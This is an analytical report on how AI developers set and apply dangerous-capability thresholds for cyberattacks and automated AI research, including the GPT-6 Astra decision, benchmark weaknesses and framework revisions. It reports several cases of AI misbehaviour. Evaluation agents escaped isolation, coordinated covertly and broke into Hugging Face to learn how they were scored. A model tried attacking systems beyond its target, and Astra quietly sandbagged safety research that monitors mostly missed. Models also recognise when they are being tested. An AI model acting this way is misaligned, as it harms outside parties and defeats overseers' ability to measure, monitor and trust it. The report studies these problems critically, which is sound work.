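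Google runs early-warning evaluations to detect when a model is approaching the critical level, and sets an alert threshold below that level. It may base an alert on test results, expert opinion and other information. The alert should trigger if a model might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. After an alert, Google analyses how close the model is and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level, Google may instead change the alert threshold.

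The alert works only if the gap between the two thresholds is larger than the improvement between assessments. Suppose the critical level is a score of 80 per cent on some test, and the alert goes off at 60. A model that gains 15 points between assessments will trigger the alert before it reaches the critical level. OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rose 49 points in three months. A jump of that size could take a model from 35 to 84 per cent, past both thresholds at once. Google says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the gap too small.

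If a model reaches the cyber level, Google needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it to outside users. Google also recommends security strong enough to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals from stealing the weights. It does not recommend protection against the most capable states, reasoning that automated defence would limit the damage from a theft and that stronger security would slow innovation. Google's misuse safeguards apply only to external release, whereas OpenAI's Critical level also covers development.

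Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capabilities in 2025, and the company sped up its work on safeguards in response. Gemini 3 Pro also passed the alert threshold that November, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. The model solved nearly all the hard challenges in the first version of Google's cyber test, but it did not solve any challenge in a newer, harder set from start to finish.

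Google DeepMind (2025) describes a lower tier of "tracked" levels, added to its framework in April 2026, that does not cover cyberattacks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the new tier and the stronger security standard but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph and does not name who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

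### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra shows each step from threshold to safeguards. The company starts with two threat scenarios, one in which a criminal or hostile state uses the model to attack well-protected systems and one in which the model carries out such an attack without being asked.

The next step is testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes six automated benchmarks, along with longer exercises that OpenAI's own experts supervised and tests by Irregular, an outside security company. Several of the results compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at High:

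| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

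The card gives an "indicative threshold" for each biology test, often based on the scores of human experts, but gives none for the cyber benchmarks. The cyber results were therefore evidence for a judgement, and no particular score made Astra a Critical model.

The supervised exercises match the wording of the Critical threshold most closely. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, and asked it to find unknown flaws and break in. The experts could intervene for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to that version took another 12 hours. Breaking into the operating system took less than 12 hours.

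A strict reader of the threshold could have kept Astra at High, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI weighed all the evidence and reached the more cautious conclusion. That is defensible, because a model that can break one well-defended browser in two days can probably break others, and Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases in Irregular's tests.

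On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, and the model went on sale two days later.

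OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough. When tested with attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. A small group of testers got access to its advanced cyber abilities first, and other approved defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also block some legitimate security work.

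OpenAI has since classified two more models as Critical, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates the tests that informed this judgement from those included only for information. The Critical designation has gone from exceptional to ordinary in under three months, much as Anthropic's lower weapons threshold came to apply to all its strongest models.

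### Saturated and contaminated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both tests it had used to assess High, including the capture-the-flag set on which GPT-5 had scored 27 per cent 13 months earlier. Saturation doesn't invalidate a test's earlier finding that models had reached High, and a perfect score still supports that finding. But a saturated test can't show how far above the threshold a model is, or how fast it is approaching the next one.

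Replacement tests may not last long either. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Earlier simulations usually contained a planted weakness, so a persistent attacker would eventually find a way in. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and nobody had deliberately left a way in.

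GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network therefore clearly separated the High model from the two Critical ones, but it can't rank models stronger than these two. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

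Contamination also inflates scores, because benchmarks often use public flaws that may appear in a model's training data. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web pages' code. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw but received full credit for exploiting a different published flaw that it recalled.

OpenAI suspected that the perfect score was inflated, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. Its lead therefore can't be explained entirely by test material in its training data. However, newly published flaws are useful for testing only briefly, because the next model may train on published accounts of them.

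Scoring can also be inaccurate. OpenAI found that the public scoring program for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered, so the company added a second AI system to check. It also changed how it scored ExploitBench, which raised results slightly. Both changes seem reasonable, but because of them readers can't safely compare scores across OpenAI's reports.

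### Attempts, tools and budgets

A cyber score belongs to a model together with its tools, its spending limit and the number of attempts it gets. The number of attempts matters especially in hacking, because an attacker can usually see at once whether an attempt has worked and needs only one success. Suppose a model breaks into a certain system on 5 per cent of its attempts, and each attempt costs $50:

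| Attempts | Cost | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 5% |
| 10 | $500 | 40% |
| 50 | $2,500 | 92% |

The single-attempt score alone would make this model look almost harmless. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, so it overstates the danger where defenders are alert. The price is realistic, though. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run through Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

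The best setup can also be far more elaborate than an ordinary benchmark run. For the browser and operating system exercises, OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, with web access and its highest reasoning effort. OpenAI still describes its evaluations in the card as a lower bound, because better instructions, further training or more time might reveal more ability. A threshold judgement based on them should therefore leave a margin, as Google's alert threshold does.

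### From a score to actual harm

Most benchmarks leave out the defenders. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching Zero Energy, and that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The AI Security Institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The result shows what the model can do against a well-designed network that nobody is monitoring, and a real attacker would have more to overcome.

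Irregular's results suggest how much this could matter. On its shorter challenges, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52 per cent of the time at evading detection. If an attack had to slip past three independent checks, each with that success rate, the chance of remaining unnoticed would be:

0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52 = 14%

The figure is only an illustration, because real checks vary in difficulty and are rarely independent. Some attacks also succeed before anyone can react. Without waiting for a test with live defenders, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

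A high score can also reflect an ability that reduces harm. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from general release and gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first. These discoveries are good evidence that high benchmark scores correspond to real ability, since the flaws were in products people use. But whether a flaw leads to an attack or a repair depends on who finds it first and how quickly users install the update, which benchmark scores don't measure.

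### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. During the test, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were running on an unreleased model other than Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

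METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on an outside company. They appeared to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, more than to steal the answers.

The incident counters a common objection to cyber benchmarks, that success in a laboratory is weak evidence of success against live targets. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a working company with its own security, although Fouad Matin of OpenAI had told Axios in December 2025 that any defended environment would catch long brute-force attacks fairly easily. Many agents also worked together, which tests of a single agent would not have measured.

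The incident's implications for the threshold are less clear. OpenAI had not yet placed any model at Critical; Astra later became the first. The agents' attack resembles the second Critical condition, an attack planned and carried out from a general goal, except that nobody had given them this goal. One break-in doesn't show that a model could do the same to many targets, and people can reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face was "hardened". But a model below Critical caused harm during testing, before most of the protections required for releasing a High model would have applied.

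OpenAI replies that tests it ran afterwards indicate its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack. That is reassuring about customers' use of its models, but evaluators often switch those safeguards off because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. The most accurate tests of a dangerous ability are therefore also the most likely to release it if the laboratory's isolation fails.

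The incident changed how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models, stronger isolation from the internet, and automated monitors that page staff when they detect a serious violation. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It has promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, though its November assessments still used the High and Critical levels.

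OpenAI then adapted the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of its assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. The test measures how a model tends to behave, which neither company's cyber threshold includes. OpenAI later added a caution to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

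### Choosing the test and the setup

The simplest way for a developer to change a cyber result without changing the model is to choose a different test. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench but 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. ExploitBench gives partial credit and counts the combined results of five attempts. ExploitGym gives credit only for a complete attack through the intended flaw, and stops the model after a set number of tokens. Both scores are accurate, so a company could report the ExploitGym score to avoid reaching a threshold, or the ExploitBench score to sell a security product.

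The size of the improvement also depends on how successes are counted. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long scenarios at least once and Sol solved six, a ratio of 1.5. Averaged over all attempts, Astra succeeded 59 per cent of the time and Sol 27 per cent, a ratio of 2.2. OpenAI's system card reports the figures needed for both comparisons, but a developer could make the improvement look smaller or larger by publishing only one.

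Weak elicitation is harder for outsiders to detect. OpenAI published cyber results for the version of Astra available to approved defenders. If it had tested only the version that ordinary customers use, refusals would have lowered the scores, even though someone who stole the weights could probably have trained the model to stop refusing. A developer can also lower a score by giving the model few tokens or poor tools, and can describe either choice as a way to save money.

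Developers also have a reason to report high scores on cyber tests, which was hardly true of biological weapons tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the perfect ExploitBench score among the model's achievements, although the system card warns that contamination may have inflated it. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket complains that the announcement contrasted Astra's good behaviour with Sol's but left out independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers. OpenAI had disclosed those results in the system card, where fewer people would look.

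Both companies acknowledge some of these problems. OpenAI flagged the contamination itself, built a replacement test and published Irregular's less impressive results alongside its own. Google says it tries to test models with tools and computing budgets like a real attacker's, and accepts that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Neither framework sets the tests, the budget and the counting method before the model exists, whereas Hong and colleagues registered their main measure for the laboratory trial in advance.

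If a developer fixes every part of a test in advance, the test may be saturated by the time the developer needs it. A developer could still commit early to its counting method and minimum budget and replace only the tasks. Outside testers offer another check. The AI Security Institute, for example, chose its own network and reported every run. But outside testers can measure only the ability a model shows during testing, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

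## Automated AI research and thresholds the developer judges itself

No control list has an entry for a model that speeds up AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set a threshold for this capability, because a company that improves its models much faster could build models with other dangerous capabilities before it has safeguards ready for them. The speed-up would happen inside the company, where outsiders see little of it. Each company wrote its own definition of the threshold, can change the wording, holds most of the evidence and decides whether its models have reached the threshold.

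### How the companies define it

Anthropic added its threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, a model reached the lower level if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. The upper level required a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, the combined gain from more computing and better methods. When Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026, it kept only one threshold, which it has since revised twice. OpenAI and Google have also changed their definitions.

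| Company and date | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Lower: replace an entry-level remote researcher. Upper: dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Top level: among other routes, do AI research without human help |
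| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automated research, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Lower: speed up AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Upper: automate the whole research pipeline cheaply |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Lower: AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates. Upper: automate any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

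Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets several conditions for the doubling. The pace of progress must be twice what the company would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly have caused much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to lead to even faster progress.

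In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If chip supply still limits computing to a threefold gain, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress on methods. On these figures, Google's original example of tripling algorithmic progress is about the same speed-up as Anthropic's current threshold. Doubling progress on methods alone would give a gain of 3 × 9 = 27, only one and a half times the normal pace.

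If Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and pay for ambitious security research. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer could stop even its own chief executive from using the models to cause a catastrophe.

### Saturated tests and staff surveys

Companies first tested for this ability with sets of research tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a small model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model had saturated most of its automated tests for the lower level. Anthropic judged the model to be below that level mainly from a survey, in which none of 16 employees thought better tools could let it replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

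The same employees' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. Today's tools are far better, but the trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports. Anthropic's employees also have a financial interest in the company, which would face new duties if they answered yes.

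Anthropic argued that month that the risk from automated research was very low. METR saw additional non-public material but still concluded, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

Harder tests are difficult to build. A useful set must contain tasks that the best models fail, and testers usually need skilled people to attempt each task to learn how long it takes. Three attempts at a week-long task take three weeks of expert time, and a new model may solve the task soon afterwards. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report from METR's own evaluations that models' AI R&D capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

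### OpenAI's figures on real research tasks

OpenAI has begun to measure how its agents perform on the work its researchers give them. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

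The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents finish tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by how long the task would take a person:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

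These rates are much lower than benchmark results would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. On benchmarks, he puts the horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours for 80 per cent reliability. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 177 times that at Google, which makes the in-house horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real research is often badly specified. But the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and some tasks that researchers give agents may be impossible for anyone.

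In-house success rates are also hard to compare over time because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI reports that its researchers now give agents longer and higher-level tasks. If researchers delegate harder work as agents improve, the success rate understates the improvement.

### Why task success doesn't give the pace of research

An invented example shows how weakly the two are connected. Suppose a research step takes a person three hours of work, followed by three hours of waiting for an experiment to run. An agent attempts the work first, which costs the person half an hour for instructions and checking. If the agent fails, the person does the work after all. With a success rate *p*, the step takes:

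0.5 + 3 × (1 − *p*) + 3 hours

| Success rate | Hours per step | Speed-up over 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 5.8 | 1.03 |
| 46% | 5.1 | 1.17 |
| 79% | 4.1 | 1.45 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.71 |

Doubling the success rate from 23 to 46 per cent makes the step only about 13 per cent faster, and even a perfect agent doesn't double the speed, because the experiment still takes three hours. OpenAI likewise expects that, on a larger scale, as agents take over more tasks, the ones they can't do will take up more of researchers' time and hold back progress, and that the supply of computing may hold it back too.

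The example could also be too pessimistic. A researcher can run several agents at once and start another project while they work, and agents can try ideas that nobody would have had time for. Even a low success rate can be useful if checking the results takes little effort. Ten independent attempts at a task with a 25 per cent success rate produce at least one success 94 per cent of the time. However, in the six months before the September report, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention, so human attention was still a limit.

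### The measured speed-up at Anthropic

The alternative is to measure how quickly the models themselves improve. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

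METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

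An estimate of 1.9 is just short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, and the interval extends to both sides of 2. Much also depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison. Epoch AI, which created the original index, found that the best scores of all developers began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, their pace since October 2025 is roughly:

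- 1.9 times the pace of 2024–25
- 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6 times the pace before April 2024

Anthropic's February wording used the progress of 2018–2024 as its baseline. By that standard, the industry had nearly doubled its pace in 2024, before AI was doing much of the research. The present wording avoids that false alarm by setting the baseline at the fastest pace Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. The higher baseline also makes the threshold harder to reach.

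### Whether any company has reached its threshold

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". According to Naam, Anthropic expects to soon reach the point where AI doubles its pace of progress.

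OpenAI judged in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached High for self-improvement. In September it measured its agents against the intern goal, which isn't a level in its framework, and did not say whether they had reached High. A system that completes tasks lasting a few days, and works three days for each day a human works, might be as useful to a researcher as a mid-career engineer, even though an intern sounds less capable. Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below its thresholds for AI research. It has since started publishing data on internal use with its newer Gemini 4 model, which Naam used for his comparison.

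Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, could be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but its evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and in OpenAI's data, agents do much worse on some other kinds of work.

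### Wording that leaves the decision open

A missile inspector needs a weight and a distance, but Anthropic must make three judgments to apply its threshold: what pace of progress it would otherwise have expected, whether it is "plausible" that automation explains much of the difference, and whether further acceleration "seems likely". Honest analysts with the same data could disagree on each of these, and a company that wanted to avoid the threshold would need to doubt only one.

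OpenAI's High level compares a model's usefulness with that of an imaginary assistant in 2024, and nobody can now test that comparison. Its Critical level is more concrete. It requires AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and to keep up that pace for several months. But after four months, the company would already have built about four new generations, each with its own dangers. The Critical level also has an early indicator, a research agent better than human scientists, but deciding whether an agent meets it again requires judgement.

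New laws may encourage vague wording. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This may give developers a reason to promise only to "consider" a pause, since that is harder to break than a promise to pause.

### Changing the definition as models approach it

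Anthropic has removed a threshold more than once as its models improved. In October 2024 it changed a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which led to more testing but did not automatically require stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first described did not justify those safeguards. It removed the entry-level researcher threshold on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6. At the time, it was relying on a staff survey to show that its best model was still below that threshold. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had promised to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model reached the threshold, and the new policy contains no such commitment.

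The latest revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date that METR's review covers. Under it, the threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but only makes up for a decline in other sources of progress. Suppose the pace would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it at its old level. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, but the measured pace hasn't changed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The exclusion makes sense if the worry is runaway progress, but less sense if the worry is that a company now depends on AI researchers whose work its staff can't fully check, since that would be equally true at a constant pace.

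This particular change probably did not decide the July assessment, although the timing looks bad. METR found that progress had accelerated, so the case of a constant pace did not arise. Anthropic also published its reasons and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Some of the early definitions were poor. An "entry-level researcher" does many different things, and a model might do most of them better than any person but fail at a few, and so never fully replace the researcher. Williams and Freund report another argument for the rewrite. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to take very burdensome measures or pause, which gave it a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to keep making promises it won't follow.

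Companies sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI did so for Astra's hacking ability, but it could still sell the model with added safeguards. The stakes are higher for AI research, because the most effective safeguard may be to slow the research itself.

### When the test comes, and which models it covers

For most dangerous capabilities, most of the harm would come after release, so a test before release is early enough. But a model that speeds up research has its effect as soon as the company's own staff start using it, so a release test may come months too late.

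Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misaligned behaviour than those it has already analysed. But the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. The regular Risk Reports come months apart and may describe the position up to 30 days before publication. METR's review of the July models came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered, and Anthropic had released two newer models in September alone. If progress was twice as fast as before, those 113 days were equivalent to more than seven months at the old pace.

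Anthropic also tests less often than it first promised. Its original policy required a full assessment every three months. In October 2024 it extended this to six months of accumulated improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI still regards a full safety case as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides safeguards between research, internal use and public release. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law also requires frameworks to cover internal use.

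However, restricting one model may barely slow the research. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing it gave to models of Astra's class for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent within a week. Researchers moved to other models, and increased use of those models offset about 85 per cent of the fall. To control the pace of research, a threshold would have to limit the company's total research computing, and none of the three definitions does that.

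### Clauses that depend on competitors

Frameworks often allow a developer to relax its duties if competitors lack safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Since February 2026, Anthropic has had lighter duties by default, and its stricter promises depend on its lead or on its competitors' safeguards.

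Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to adopt. This could raise standards across the industry, but the company doesn't promise to delay a model until its safeguards have caught up.

These conditions are especially hard to check for AI research. Anthropic would need "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a model above the threshold, but that evidence is in the competitors' internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". If every company does the same, none can establish that the conditions for its strictest promises hold, so each can continue without slowing down or breaking its policy.

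### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12:

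| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The lowest combined score is for analysing risks, the area that includes quantified thresholds. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" in their frameworks without explaining how to measure them. A company could improve its governance by copying a competitor, but it would find few useful examples of how to define risk tolerance.

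The study also found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification. Unless a company logs its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change relaxes a commitment or corrects a mistake. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

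Stelling and colleagues assessed what the documents promise, not what the companies do, so a low score doesn't show that a company behaves badly. They also accept that scoring involves judgement. AI developers lack the decades of accidents and statistics that airlines and nuclear operators learned from. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

A numerical threshold would also need a fixed method of measurement to be useful, such as the technical notes in a control list provide. Anthropic's AI research threshold now contains a figure, a doubling, but METR's estimates of the pace still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis.

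### What outside reviewers can do

External review has grown during 2026. METR has published two critical reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research, and in both it disagreed with the company on an important point. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Under the policy, reviewers have to comment on whether the redactions are justified. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

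Naam calls Anthropic's redactions "irresponsible" for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and points to OpenAI's figures as the better example. OpenAI published more about its own work, but it chose the measures itself. METR could examine Anthropic's unpublished data and reach its own conclusion, although readers can't check much of the reasoning. In both cases, the company makes the final decision about whether it has crossed its threshold, though METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic.

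### When the model affects its own test

A threshold test relies on the model doing its best. On 4 November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and thought open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases.

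The finding shows that a task's description can lower a model's score by more than a third without any visible refusal. The same model would have triggered an alert set at 15 per cent under one description but not the other. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can't easily score high without the ability. But the experiment does not show that Astra was trying to stay below a threshold, or that it would underperform on a test of its research ability. It did better when the work was presented as capabilities research, which is closer to what such a test measures.

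If agents are less useful for safety work than for capabilities work, automation could also widen the gap in pace between the two. Thresholds based on overall progress would not detect this.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a related problem in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence. It is also difficult to check whether the suspicion affects behaviour, because only about 20 of every 500 test runs would be free of it, too few for a reliable comparison.

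The 96 per cent figure doesn't mean the model changed its behaviour in those cases or hid any ability. The institute was testing how the model tends to behave, while a threshold for AI research concerns what it can do. A model that recognises a capability test will score lower as a result only if it also has a reason to do badly.

Data from a company's real work avoids part of the problem, because the tasks are not tests. But Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, a company has to consider whether they have manipulated the evidence. OpenAI has already relied on an AI classifier to decide which of its agents' tasks had succeeded.

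## The 2026 US export order on Claude models and the NSA's classified threshold

AI developers usually decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In June 2026, the US government took that decision away from Anthropic for two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It used export law, which it had never before enforced against an AI model already in use. The order did not specify a capability threshold that the models had exceeded. Ten days earlier, President Trump had told the National Security Agency (NSA) to help set such a threshold for hacking ability. The test behind that threshold is classified, and officials have not published the threshold itself.

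### Eighteen days without the models

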